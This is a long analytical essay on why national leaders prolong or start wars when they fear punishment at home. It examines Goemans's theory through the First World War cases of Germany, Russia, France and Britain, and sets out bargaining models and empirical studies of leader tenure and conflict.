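All German men aged 25 or over could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, but the Reichstag couldn't dismiss the government. The chancellor and the generals answered only to the emperor, Kaiser Wilhelm II. Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived, elected its own parliament under a system that sorted voters into three classes by the taxes they paid. In 1908 the top class held about 4% of voters and the bottom class about 82%, but each class had the same weight in elections.

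In the last election before the war, the Social Democrats won 110 seats and became the largest party in the Reichstag. Goemans and Fey argue that the landowners, industrialists and officials who dominated Germany refused to share power with the working class, so they could compensate workers for the war only with the gains of victory. They planned to settle Germans on land in Poland and on the Baltic coast, and to make the defeated countries pay for the war so that taxes at home wouldn't have to rise. In September 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, noted with approval that the Kaiser wanted to give deserving soldiers land in Belgium and France.

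Some influential Germans were frank about the link. Alfred Hugenberg, a director of the arms manufacturer Krupp, warned fellow industrialists that soldiers would come home with a "very increased sense of power" and advised them to distract the public with fantasies about extending German territory. In *War Termination in Historical Perspective*, Herwig (2015) also quotes Theodor Wolff, a newspaper editor, who told a German diplomat early in 1917 that nobody could go on ruling "in such a reactionary manner" once the men returned from the trenches.

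Neither man ran the war, but those who did had similar worries. Roger Chickering, in a chapter of Afflerbach's *The Purpose of the First World War* (2015), describes a widespread fear among civilian and military leaders that anything short of clear victory would bring demands for democracy or even revolution.

### Did bad news raise Germany's terms?

Germany's leaders knew early on that they might not win. On 18 November 1914 the head of the army, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany could not defeat Britain, France and Russia together. Falkenhayn wanted a separate peace with Russia in return for an indemnity and small border changes. Bethmann resisted because he wanted better security for Germany and a reward that would justify the casualties to the public, and he thought further conquests in Poland would strengthen his bargaining position. When Denmark offered to mediate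 in December, he did little to encourage talks.

This episode fits the theory well, since the general recommended peace on military grounds and Bethmann, the politician, turned it down partly for domestic reasons. But Bethmann did not reject every deal. According to *Peace Initiatives*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, German officials contacted French dissidents between late 1914 and 1916 and suggested France could have peace if it paid an indemnity.

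As Germany's prospects worsened, Bethmann's terms for peace fell, while the generals pressed for more. By October 1916 he was saying privately that he would count it as a victory if Germany survived against a stronger coalition and could still negotiate credibly. Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who had taken command of the army that August, gave him a long list of annexations and indemnities to demand. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017) describes how German aims expanded in the second half of the war, as power shifted to the generals and the chance of victory shrank. That supports the theory if the generals asked for more because they feared the effects at home of a poor peace. But they may have wanted more all along and only now had the power to insist on it.

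After the Russian revolution of March 1917, the Social Democrats proposed another way to reward the public, which was to make peace without conquests and offer democratic reform instead. In April, Bethmann persuaded the Kaiser to promise a reform of the Prussian vote after the war, and in July a majority in the Reichstag drew up a resolution for a peace without forced annexations. Before it came to a vote, Hindenburg and Ludendorff threatened to resign unless Bethmann went, and the Kaiser gave way. The Reichstag passed the resolution a few days later.

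Fear of revolution could also be a reason to stop fighting. In May 1917 Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, threatened a revolution if the government kept pursuing conquests. A ruler who feared an uprising had to judge whether a disappointing peace or another hungry winter was more likely to cause one.

In autumn 1917 Germany's civilian leaders, and probably the Kaiser, were willing to consider restoring Belgium and the pre-war borders in the west, as long as Germany gained at Russia's expense. British and French leaders did not pursue the contacts. After Russia capitulated, German aims grew larger than ever, and in March 1918 the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk took a huge area from Russia. The most dramatic rise in German aims therefore came after good news, as the simplest account of bargaining in war would predict.

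### The spring offensive of 1918

Ludendorff then had to choose what to do in the west. Russia's collapse let him move 48 divisions there, which gave Germany 191 divisions against 178 for the Allies, according to 1914-1918-online's *German Spring Offensives 1918*. The advantage would last only until American troops arrived in large numbers. Germany could have stayed on the defensive and offered to give up Belgium, though the Allies might well have refused. Ludendorff instead attacked on 21 March. Almost all the senior field commanders saw the offensive as Germany's "last card", Herwig writes, and by 5 April it had led to more than 300,000 casualties.

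The offensive was certainly a high-variance choice. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that October, recalled that when he asked Ludendorff what would happen if it failed, Ludendorff replied that Germany would just have to perish.

It is less clear that Ludendorff thought the odds were poor. He was optimistic in November 1917, as Gerwarth notes in a review of David Stevenson's *1917*, because Russia was nearly out of the war and Italy had just suffered a severe defeat. He also left almost a million soldiers in the east to hold the territory Germany had conquered. A commander who thought everything depended on the attack would surely have wanted more of those men in France. (The eastern conquests were also the only large reward the regime had to show the public, so holding them might have been part of the same gamble.)

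Ludendorff's behaviour in defeat is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which a leader with nothing left to lose should keep fighting. By 1 October 1918 he was telling his staff that it was senseless to continue the war, and he demanded an immediate armistice. He also wanted liberals and Social Democrats to join the government, so that they would have to deal with the defeat. Within weeks the government abolished the three-class vote and made ministers answerable to the Reichstag, reforms that Germany's rulers had spent four years trying to avoid. Perhaps Ludendorff stopped because he had found others to take the blame, which made surrender less dangerous for him.

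### Fear for the regime and fear for oneself

Most of the German evidence concerns the future of the regime. Goemans and Fey write that a poor peace threatened the lives of Germany's leaders as well as their power, but their evidence is about the monarchy, taxes and political reform. One of their sources, the diary of Reichstag member Hans Peter Hanssen, does describe a personal risk. Hanssen wrote in December 1916 that Bethmann would soon lose office unless he dropped his opposition to unrestricted submarine warfare. Bethmann dropped it but still lost office seven months later, and he retired to his estate.

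The theory requires leaders to expect something worse than losing power. In the previous section's example, a leader would lose power but stay free after a moderate defeat, and would be punished after a disaster. Such a leader fights on only if the chance of victory is above 75%. Democratic reform would have left most Prussian landowners in that position, with less power but still free and rich. They had reason to gamble at long odds only if they dreaded losing their privileges almost as much as prison or death. Some apparently did. Goemans and Fey cite the historian Hans Gatzke, who thought that most of those who benefited from the regime saw losing their privileges as at least as serious a threat as military defeat.

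Fear for the regime helps explain why nobody replaced the leader with someone willing to settle, since any successor from the ruling class would have had the same fear. But this version of the theory is about the interests of a class, so it is hard to test with data on the fates of individual leaders.

### Russia

Russia is the thinnest of the four cases. Goemans gave it about 12 pages, compared with about 50 for each of the others.

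In February 1914 Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned Nicholas II in a memorandum that losing a war with Germany would lead to social revolution. Russia's war aims were ambitious. In the autumn of 1914 the Russians told the French that they wanted to take the imperial title away from the Kaiser's family and make Hanover an independent kingdom again, as Georges-Henri Soutou describes in Afflerbach's volume. In spring 1915 the Allies promised Russia Constantinople. Russia lost Poland to the Germans that summer, but in December 1916 Nicholas was still telling his troops that there could be no peace until Russia had Constantinople and a reunited Poland.

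Making peace would also have been dangerous for him. In a speech to parliament in November 1916, the liberal politician Pavel Milyukov listed the government's failures and asked whether they were stupidity or treason. Rumours that the court was plotting a separate peace were widespread, so accepting even generous German terms might have seemed to confirm them.

There are other good explanations for Russia's refusal to settle. It had promised Britain and France in September 1914 not to make a separate peace, and it depended on their loans. It also had some reason to hope for victory, since the Allied general staffs agreed in November 1916 that the next year's campaign would be decisive. Nicholas may have refused moderate terms because he feared for his throne, because he wanted to keep his word, or because he expected to win.

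### France and Britain

French war aims followed events at the front fairly closely. After stopping the German advance on the Marne in September 1914, the government decided that it had to end "the hegemony of Prussian militarism" as well as recover the occupied territory and Alsace-Lorraine. In 1916, after the defence of Verdun and a promising start on the Somme, ministers drew up aims that included much of the Saar coalfield and a free hand in the Rhineland. Soutou finds that French aims became more cautious after the offensive of April 1917 failed.

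British leaders were confident at the end of 1916. The country's top soldier, General William Robertson, assured the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, that Britain could win. Lloyd George demanded full reparation and the removal of the "Prussian military caste", terms that his government knew Germany would reject. By January 1918 Russia had collapsed and the British offensive in Flanders had gained little despite heavy losses. Lloyd George then said publicly that Britain was not fighting to destroy Germany's imperial constitution.

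British politicians could also reward the public without conquest. In 1918 Parliament more than doubled the electorate and gave the vote to women over 30. Before then, around 40% of British men could not vote in national elections, so Germany looked more democratic judged by the breadth of the franchise alone. The important difference was that Britain's parliament, unlike Germany's, could remove the government.

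Both countries therefore behaved roughly as the theory predicts, lowering their terms when the war went badly. But neither government ever concluded that it was likely to lose, so the two cases don't show that democratic leaders will accept defeat. In November 1917, when the outlook was poor, the French parliament installed Georges Clemenceau, who promised to fight to the end. Even in a democracy, a politician could go to prison for trying to end the war too soon. Two months after Clemenceau took office, his government arrested Joseph Caillaux, a former prime minister who favoured a negotiated peace, and a court later convicted him over contacts with the enemy.

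### What became of the Kaiser, Ludendorff and the Tsar

On 9 November 1918 Ludendorff's successor, Wilhelm Groener, asked 39 commanders about the mood of their troops. Only one said that the soldiers firmly supported the Kaiser. The Kaiser declined suggestions that he seek an honourable death at the front and fled to the Netherlands. The Dutch refused to hand him over for trial, and he lived in a country house there until he died in 1941.

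The Kaiser had dismissed Ludendorff in October 1918. Ludendorff went to Sweden in disguise and wrote his memoirs, then returned to Germany in 1919. He joined Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, and a court acquitted him of treason. Hindenburg fared even better, becoming president of the new republic in 1925.

Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, and the new government arrested him within days. In July 1918 the Bolsheviks shot him, his wife and their five children. Because he died 16 months after losing power, he would count as jailed, not killed, under the rules of the Archigos dataset.

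Only the Tsar was killed, the worst fate in the theory, and he lost power without having accepted any defeat, large or small. His death shows how dangerous a failing war could be to the ruler of a mixed regime. But it can't show that a moderate peace in 1915 or 1916 would have been just as dangerous, and such a peace may well have been safer.

### Rival explanations

Several other theories also explain why a losing government might fight on. They make different predictions about what would persuade it to stop.

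| Explanation | Why a losing government fights on | Prediction that sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of punishment | A moderate defeat would be about as bad for its leaders as a disaster | Leaders who could lose safely would accept moderate terms |
| Commitment problem | The enemy might break any agreement | Leaders would settle if they could trust or disarm the enemy, even if they faced punishment at home |
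| Over-optimism | Leaders believe they can still win | Terms fall once leaders privately accept that they are losing |
| Nationalist ideology | Compromise with a wicked enemy seems wrong or dangerous | Nationalists reject compromise even if they have no power or privileges to protect |
| Prospect theory | People take more risk to avoid a loss | Leaders of every kind of regime gamble when behind, even if they could retire safely |

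Reiter (2009), in *How Wars End*, argues that a state may hold out for absolute victory because it expects the enemy to break a deal, and he uses this commitment problem to explain Germany's attack in 1918. Ludendorff's views on Belgium fit his account, since he seems to have been thinking about the next war. In August 1917 he said that Germany would be completely secure only if it occupied all of Belgium and held the Flemish coast. But at the end of 1916 Bethmann had been willing to restore Belgium, on conditions, in return for Germany's lost colonies. He seems to have been thinking about rewards for the public, because, as Goemans and Fey point out, the colonies offered jobs and raw materials but would have been little use in another war with France or Britain.

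The commitment problem is more convincing as an explanation of what the Allies did. According to *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the Allies believed an autocratic Germany would try to dominate Europe again. In autumn 1918 Germany put a civilian government in charge of the negotiations, and President Wilson trusted it more than he trusted the Kaiser or the generals.

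The Allies' distrust also made defeat worse for Germany's leaders. If the Allies would accept a lasting peace only once the "Prussian military caste" was gone, its members had a reason to reject Allied terms, whether or not they feared a revolution. The commitment problem and the fear of punishment could therefore both be present, and each could make the other worse.

Over-optimism explains the spring of 1918 better than the earlier years, when Falkenhayn and later Bethmann were privately gloomy. They may have been too gloomy. In a later book on German strategy, Afflerbach argues that the outcome was undecided until relatively late in the war. He also thinks Germany's leaders were less committed to conquest than earlier historians believed, and that their peace moves offered real chances to end the war. If he is right, fighting on was less reckless than it looks in hindsight, and the Allies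 bear more of the responsibility for the war's length.

In *Biting the Bullet*, Rathbun (2023) rejects the idea that self-interest drove the German right. He argues that nationalists believed their enemies had no moral restraint, so they thought anything less than victory was unsafe and even talking about peace was dangerous. They treated demands for democracy as a selfish betrayal in the middle of a struggle for survival. On the other side, The Monkey Cage's *Why the First World War lasted so long* (2018) argues that honour influenced Britain, France and Russia's decision to dismiss the German and American peace overtures of December 1916.

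The best evidence for ideology may be the German navy's plan, in late October 1918, to send the fleet into a final battle with the British. The admirals wanted to save the fleet's honour and prepare for its rebirth, and could hardly have expected to save the monarchy. The sailors mutinied, which started the revolution. Hugenberg's advice to the industrialists suggests self-interest instead, since he recommended dreams of expansion as a distraction. Many people probably held nationalist beliefs that also suited their interests, and it is very hard to tell from their speeches which came first.

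According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, even though the average loss is the same. By the end of 1917, about 1.27 million German soldiers had died, so a return to the borders of 1914 could easily have felt like a loss. Bethmann's worry that the public would not accept peace without a reward fits this idea.

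Prospect theory doesn't easily explain why the British and French softened their terms after setbacks instead of taking ever larger risks. But the reference point is hard to identify, so someone could always say that the French felt they were losing in 1917, or that they didn't, depending on what they did next.

Reviewers of *War and Punishment* were impressed, but not all were convinced. Allan Stam thought it might be the best book by a political scientist in twenty years on how wars end. Richard Ned Lebow wrote that one could question its overall thesis but had to take it seriously. Chickering agrees with Goemans that German leaders' fears about politics at home were real and well founded. But he sees them as one of several obstacles to a negotiated peace, and concludes that the obstacles were insurmountable in every country. If he is right, differences between regimes explain less.

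### How much can four cases show?

Even if the theory had fit all four governments perfectly, the evidence would be weak. There are six ways to pick two countries out of four. If two governments refused to lower their terms and the other two lowered them, there would be a one in six chance that the two that refused were the mixed regimes, even if regime type made no difference. The fit was also imperfect, because Bethmann's terms fell while the generals' rose.

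The cases are also closely connected. French leaders held firm partly because Russia was still fighting, and Russia kept fighting partly because it had promised France that it would. Besides their mixed regimes, Germany and Russia both had emperors who commanded the army and could ignore parliament, and this alone might explain why it was harder for them to stop fighting. None of the four countries was a dictatorship in Goemans's sense, so they can't be used to test his claim that dictators settle early.

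A theory developed alongside its cases will also tend to fit them. Goemans could still learn a good deal from the German documents, because if the theory is right, leaders would have connected peace terms with their own prospects, and the documents might have shown no such connection. But the documents helped shape the theory, so they can't count as a fresh test of it.

Other countries in the same war offer a better test, and their record is mixed. Austria-Hungary, which was arguably a mixed regime, held out for gains in the Balkans to the end, as Marvin Fried shows in Afflerbach's volume. But its new emperor, Karl, also secretly offered France peace in 1917. Serbia had an elected parliament and a broad male franchise, so the theory implies that its leaders should have been more willing than most to settle. But when the enemy overran the country in late 1915, its government went into exile,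 kept fighting from Greece, and refused to reduce its aims or make a separate peace. Serbia lost a larger share of its population than any other country in the war.

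## How does fear of punishment narrow the room for a peaceful deal?

A leader who cannot accept a poor peace deal might still accept a generous one. Even if Germany's rulers feared a disappointing settlement as much as Goemans believes, Britain and France could in principle have offered them enough to stop fighting. So a theory about leaders' fear of punishment also has to explain why the other side doesn't make such an offer.

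### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war kills people and costs money, both sides would do better to agree beforehand to the settlement it would produce. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, or can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

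The same reasoning applies to two states that dispute a territory. If the whole territory is worth 1, each state has an even chance of winning and war costs each 0.05, then fighting is worth 0.45 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the first state between 0.45 and 0.55 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is the first state's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of war. If the first state had an 80% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.75 to 0.85, so a stronger state can demand more, but the range is just as wide.

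Fearon's result assumes only that there is a true probability that each side would win, that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, and that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. When something seems impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy city, states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have for construction contracts. Powell (2006) also argues that a bargaining range exists when the issue is indivisible.

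Fearon concluded that rational states fight for two main reasons. First, they may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to exaggerate it. In the $100 example, if both players were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80. Second, states may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which is the commitment problem Reiter sees in the First World War.

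Fearon treated each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. He thought it was very important in practice that leaders can gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, but he left that subject to others.

### Adding the leader's fate

Debs and Goemans took it up in their 2010 article on regime type and war. In their model, a leader values an outcome z at

u(z) = z·v + O + (I − O)·Pr(z) − c.

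Here z is the country's share of the disputed good, from 0 to 1, and v is what the whole good is worth to the leader. I is the value of being in office, and O is the value of being out of it, including any exile, prison or death that follows. Pr(z) is the leader's chance of keeping office if the country gets z. c is the cost of fighting, which applies only if there is a war.

The middle terms are shorthand for an average. A leader with a 60% chance of staying in office gets I with probability 60% and O with probability 40%, which averages to O plus 60% of the gap between them. The gap, I − O, is how much the leader personally has to lose. If it is zero, the leader cares only about the territory and the cost of war, as in Fearon's model.

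Greater fear of losing office makes a leader demand more for peace only if getting a larger share of the disputed good does not reduce the leader's chance of keeping office. War must also give the leader a better average chance of keeping office than the worst peace the leader would otherwise accept. If war made losing office more likely than that peace did, a leader with a greater fear of losing office would concede more to avoid war.

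### When no split satisfies both leaders

Suppose two leaders are in the same position, with v = 1, even odds of winning a war and a cost of 0.05. Each has a 50% chance of keeping office after an even peace. That chance rises or falls by 4 percentage points for each tenth of the territory the leader gains or gives up. It is 90% after victory and 30% after defeat, so a leader who goes to war has a 60% chance on average.

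An even peace is worth 0.5 + O + 0.5(I − O) to each leader, and war is worth 0.45 + O + 0.6(I − O). War takes 0.05 from each leader but raises the chance of keeping office by ten percentage points. When I − O exceeds 0.5, the gain outweighs the loss, so both leaders prefer war to an even split. An uneven split makes peace even worse for the leader who gets less, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Their countries would still be better off with any split between 0.45 and 0.55 than with war.

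A harsher fate after losing office widens the gap by lowering O. Suppose office is worth 0.2, a safe retirement is worth 0 and punishment is worth −1. The table includes the 7% and 41% risks of punishment that Debs and Goemans found for democratic and nondemocratic leaders, but the other numbers are invented.

| Risk of punishment after losing office | O | I − O | Smallest share the leader will accept |
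| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0.472 |
| 7% | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.479 |
| 41% | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.509 |
| Certain | −1 | 1.20 | 0.547 |

Peace is possible only if the two leaders' smallest acceptable shares add up to no more than 1. If each leader faces a 7% risk of punishment, they can agree on any split that gives one of them between 0.479 and 0.521. With these numbers, no deal is possible once both leaders' risk rises above 30%. At 41%, for example, each leader would accept only more than half.

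The leaders in this example will fight even if they know everything about each other and trust each other completely, so better intelligence or outside guarantees would not prevent the fighting.

But this result depends heavily on the assumption that war improves a leader's average chance of survival. In the example, victory raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points compared with an even peace, while defeat lowers it by only 20. If the chances were 80% after victory and 20% after defeat, war would give the same 50% chance as an even peace. Fear would then narrow the range of possible deals without ever closing it, and leaders certain of punishment could still agree on any split between about 0.47 and 0.53. With chances of 70% and 10%, the range would widen to between about 0.39 and 0.61, because leaders would have more to fear from war than from peace. Harsh punishment can therefore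 make peace easier or harder, depending on whether war or peace is more dangerous for the leader.

### When only one leader is afraid

A leader with little to fear can often concede enough to satisfy one who is in danger. In the table, a leader facing a 41% risk will settle for 0.509, and an opponent facing a 7% risk will give up as much as 0.521, so they can agree on a split slightly in the frightened leader's favour. This is partly why Debs and Goemans offered their model as an explanation for the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. A deal should be easiest between two democratic leaders and hardest between two nondemocratic ones.

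The safer leader will concede only so much. In the example, a leader who is certain of punishment will accept no less than 0.547, which is more than the opponent will give.

Goemans and Fey reached a related result with their model of leaders who gamble when they are behind, in which fighting itself harms neither side. The leader who is ahead must either offer better terms than the military situation justifies or let the opponent gamble. In the model, the choice depends on whose supporters care more about the outcome. If the leading side's supporters care more, their leader has more to lose from a gamble and offers the better terms. If the trailing side's supporters care more, satisfying their leader would require too large a concession, and the gamble goes ahead.

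Goemans and Fey use the model to explain the winter of 1916–17. British leaders knew that Germany might turn to unrestricted submarine warfare, and on 28 December the cabinet learned that it would probably begin in or after March. Britain still did not soften Lloyd George's terms. On 9 January Germany's leaders chose the submarine campaign, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey argue that Britain preferred to face this gamble rather than offer the terms needed to prevent it.

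The model fits the order of events. But British leaders also expected to win and wanted to remove what they saw as a lasting threat, so they had reasons to refuse a generous peace whatever Germany's rulers feared. Germany's civilian and military leaders also wanted different things, so it is hard to say what offer would have been generous enough.

### What Debs and Goemans tested

Debs and Goemans tested their argument on 1,860 leaders between 1919 and 2003. For nondemocratic leaders, defeat in war raised the risk of losing office and victory lowered it. They found no significant effect of either on democratic leaders' risk. Together with the difference in punishment after losing office, this suggests that nondemocratic leaders have more to gain and more to lose from a war than democratic leaders do.

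The comparison between regimes is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between the two groups was only weakly significant. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if it is about the same size in both. Suppose defeat raised the risk of removal by an estimated 30 percentage points for dictators and 15 for democrats, with a standard error of 10 points each. Only the first estimate would be clearly different from zero, but the 15-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

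The result for victory also seems to conflict with Chiozza and Goemans's earlier finding that winning does not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. An average over all leaders could hide a benefit that only nondemocratic leaders receive. Still, war becomes attractive in the worked example only because victory helps a leader more than defeat hurts, so the model depends heavily on the benefit of victory.

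Debs and Goemans found that civilian dictators fared better after losing office than military rulers and monarchs did, and also fought less. This comparison among dictatorships is arguably more persuasive than one between democracies and dictatorships, which differ in so many ways, from the press to the courts, that it is hard to attribute their behaviour to what happens to former leaders. Civilian and military dictatorships have more in common. Debs also argues that a deposed general is especially dangerous to a successor, which is an independent reason to expect military rulers to be punished more harshly.

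But soldiers who take power may be more willing to use force regardless of what they expect to happen to them after losing office, and monarchs may care more about territory that their families have ruled for generations. A better test would compare rulers of the same type who faced different risks, such as military dictators with and without a safe place to go. Even then, a ruler's own aggressive foreign policy might have put him in danger, so the researcher would have to measure the danger before the conflict began.

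### Does a democrat's office depend more on war?

Many political scientists think democratic leaders depend more than other leaders on success in war to stay in office. Much of this work builds on *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson 1995), which used wars between 1816 and 1975 to estimate how a leader's risk of losing office changed over time after entering a war. Defeat and heavy losses raised this risk for leaders of every kind. Long experience in office protected authoritarian leaders much more than democratic ones. Democratic leaders also chose wars with a lower risk of defeat, as they might if they had more to fear from losing.

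*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) explains why this might be. A leader can reward supporters with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods such as contracts and well-paid posts. If a ruler spends $100 million on private rewards, each supporter gets $1 million when the ruler depends on 100 people, but only $10 when the ruler depends on 10 million voters. The 100 have a strong reason to keep the ruler in power even after a lost war, provided they expect to keep their places. The voters can expect similar treatment from the next government, so they have little reason to forgive a failure.

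A new dictator doesn't have this protection yet. In the model, leaders gradually learn which supporters they like and trust, and replace the others. Early on, a supporter can't be sure of keeping his place in the next reshuffle. After several years, most of the unwanted supporters have gone, and those who remain can expect to keep receiving rewards. The dictator can then take risks abroad that a new dictator or an elected leader would avoid. Valenzuela Correa and Smith cite Saddam Hussein, who had ruled for more than ten years when he was defeated in Kuwait and stayed in power.

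A further analysis covered militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, involving 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New leaders had similarly low chances of entering a dispute whether they depended on many supporters or few. With more time in office, the chance fell slightly for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats, most clearly when they started the dispute themselves.

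This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show directly that established autocrats survive defeat more easily. A ruler may become more aggressive after years in power because nobody dares to disagree any more, or because the army has become stronger. Democratic leaders who are likely to lose office anyway are an exception in the model, since they may start a dispute as a gamble for resurrection.

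Both sides in this debate may treat dictators as too similar. Croco and Weeks found in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016) that a war's outcome affects how long nondemocratic leaders stay in office if they are responsible for the war and their country's institutions leave them vulnerable to removal. That would fit the contrast between Saddam Hussein and General Galtieri.

The two sides could also both be partly right if they measure sensitivity differently. Suppose defeat raises a democrat's annual risk of losing office from 30% to 45%, and a dictator's from 5% to 15%. The democrat's risk rises by more percentage points, but the dictator's triples. Debs and Goemans's formula uses the rise in percentage points, multiplied by what the leader would lose. With the gaps in the table for 7% and 41% risks of punishment, the result is about 0.04 for the democrat and 0.06 for the dictator, so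 the dictator still has more at stake. With those gaps, a democrat's hold on office would have to be more than twice as sensitive to defeat as a dictator's for the democrat to have as much to fear.

### The wars that leaders avoid

The evidence on tenure comes only from wars that happened, and leaders choose many of those wars themselves. If 50 of 100 prime ministers would lose office after a defeat, and those 50 fight only when they are almost certain to win, nearly all the recorded defeats will belong to the 50 who would survive one. A researcher would then conclude that defeat does democratic leaders little harm, because the leaders it would harm most had avoided the risk. This selection effect is a serious objection to Debs and Goemans, since Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that democratic leaders choose safer wars. Those choices also leave few democratic defeats to study, so a real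 effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

A defender of Debs and Goemans can reply that dictators choose their wars too. If vulnerable dictators also avoid risky wars, selection hides part of the effect for them as well, so selection can explain the difference between regimes only if it is stronger among democratic leaders. Selection may also work in the other direction. Voters who know that their leaders normally fight only when they expect to win may see a defeat as a sign of unusually poor judgement and punish it more harshly. Neither reply rules out the objection, because democratic leaders do seem to choose their wars more carefully than dictators.

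Wars that begin with a surprise attack are useful for studying how war affects support for a government, because the government under attack didn't choose them. *Interstate conflict can reduce support for incumbents* (2022) examines the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel while an opinion poll was under way. The study compares answers given before and after the attack, and links military deaths to voting records from four national elections. Although Israel won, the war and its casualties reduced support for the governing parties and their leaders, and increased support for the opposition. Golda Meir's party still won the election that December, but with fewer seats, and she resigned as prime minister the following April.

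The Israeli result suggests that even a victorious war can hurt a democratic leader politically. If that is common, the condition that makes fear dangerous in Debs and Goemans's model is often not met in democracies, and leaders who want to keep office have a reason to offer more for peace. But one war over a country's own territory is limited evidence, and a distant war against a weak enemy could affect a leader's political standing very differently.

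## Do leaders who fear a coup or revolt start more conflicts?

A leader in trouble at home might start a war as well as prolong one. Political scientists have long suspected that insecure leaders start diversionary wars, and they give three main reasons. A leader can blame a foreign enemy for failures at home. A foreign threat can unite people behind the government. And a leader who will probably lose office soon anyway may gamble for resurrection.

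*Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders start fewer conflicts as their risk of losing office rises, the opposite of what all three arguments imply.

### Insecure leaders started fewer crises

The analysis covers 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992, with a separate entry for each leader in each year, so it can link a conflict to the leader who started it and not just to the country. The United States has two entries for 1953, one for Truman, who left office that January, and one for Eisenhower, who started a crisis with Guatemala later that year.

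A leader's risk of losing office may lead to conflict, but conflict may also raise that risk. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans first predicted each leader's chance of losing office and chance of starting a crisis from facts such as the type of regime, economic growth and the leader's age. They then tested whether the predicted risk of losing office affected the chance of starting a crisis, and the reverse. This works only if some facts directly affect one outcome and not the other. For example, they assumed that a leader's age affects survival in office but not the decision to start a crisis, and that the number of land borders affects crises but not survival.

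The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would start a crisis in a given year.

| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

In every kind of regime, secure leaders were about three times as likely to start a crisis as insecure ones. Leaders became more likely to lose office as the risk of a crisis rose, so there was no sign that people rallied behind a threatened government. Democratic leaders started about half as many crises as autocrats overall, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for their greater risk of losing office. Chiozza and Goemans concluded that democratic leaders may be more peaceful because they are less secure.

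This is puzzling because a crisis seemed to improve almost any leader's chances of staying in office. The leader of a mixed regime had about a 15% chance of losing office in a year of peace, compared with 7% after winning a crisis, 8% after a draw and 13% after a defeat. Perhaps leaders mostly started crises that they expected to go well, in which case the figures are little guide to what would have happened to a desperate leader who started one at random.

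Some of the estimated effect of insecurity probably came from how the study handled crisis outcomes. A win or a draw lowered a leader's predicted risk of losing office in the year the crisis ended, which was often the year it began. Leaders who had just started a successful crisis would therefore look unusually secure. When Chiozza and Goemans allowed outcomes to affect both sides of the analysis directly, the effect fell by half but remained statistically significant.

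### Elections and coups

The 2003 study treated every way of losing office as the same. A prime minister who was behind in the polls and a general whose officers were plotting against him could both have a high risk of removal, although only the general was likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans separated the risk of regular removal from the risk of forcible removal.

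An invented example shows how combining the two kinds of insecure leader could produce the earlier result. Suppose secure leaders start a crisis in 3% of years, leaders who expect to lose an election in 1%, and leaders who expect a coup in 6%. If three-quarters of insecure leaders expect to lose an election, which is roughly the share of removals that were regular, and the rest expect a coup, then insecure leaders overall start a crisis in 2.25% of years. A researcher who combined the two groups would conclude that insecurity makes leaders more peaceful, even though leaders who expected a coup started crises at twice the rate of secure leaders.

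The book describes three mechanisms. Peace through insecurity applies to leaders who expect a regular removal. War does little to help them stay, and it could turn a comfortable retirement into something much worse. Gambling for survival applies to leaders who expect a forcible removal and start a conflict because victory would make them safer. It is gambling for resurrection with a coup or revolt as the threat, and with the leader starting the conflict instead of prolonging it. In fighting for survival, the fighting itself protects the leader, whoever wins. (Goemans used the same phrase as the title of his 2000 article on how wars end, but here it has this narrower meaning.)

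Fighting can protect a ruler from a coup or revolt. It gives him a reason to send disloyal regiments to the border, far from the palace, and lets him arrest opponents as traitors. He can also attack the neighbouring country where rebels train and buy weapons.

Suppose two leaders each have a 40% chance of losing office this year if they stay at peace. One would lose an election and retire safely, while the other would lose power in a coup and be punished. As in the earlier example of mixed regimes, keeping office is worth 1, losing it safely is worth 0, and losing it with punishment is worth −3. Each could start a war with a 30% chance of victory. A leader who wins stays in office, and one who does not win has a 50% chance of being overthrown and punished.

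The war is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3)) = −0.4 to both leaders. Peace is worth 0.6 to the leader who fears an election, so that leader avoids war. Peace is worth only −0.6 to the leader who fears a coup, so that leader attacks. War lowers the chance of losing office from 40% to 35% for both leaders, and they choose differently because only the leader who fears a coup would be punished after losing office in peacetime.

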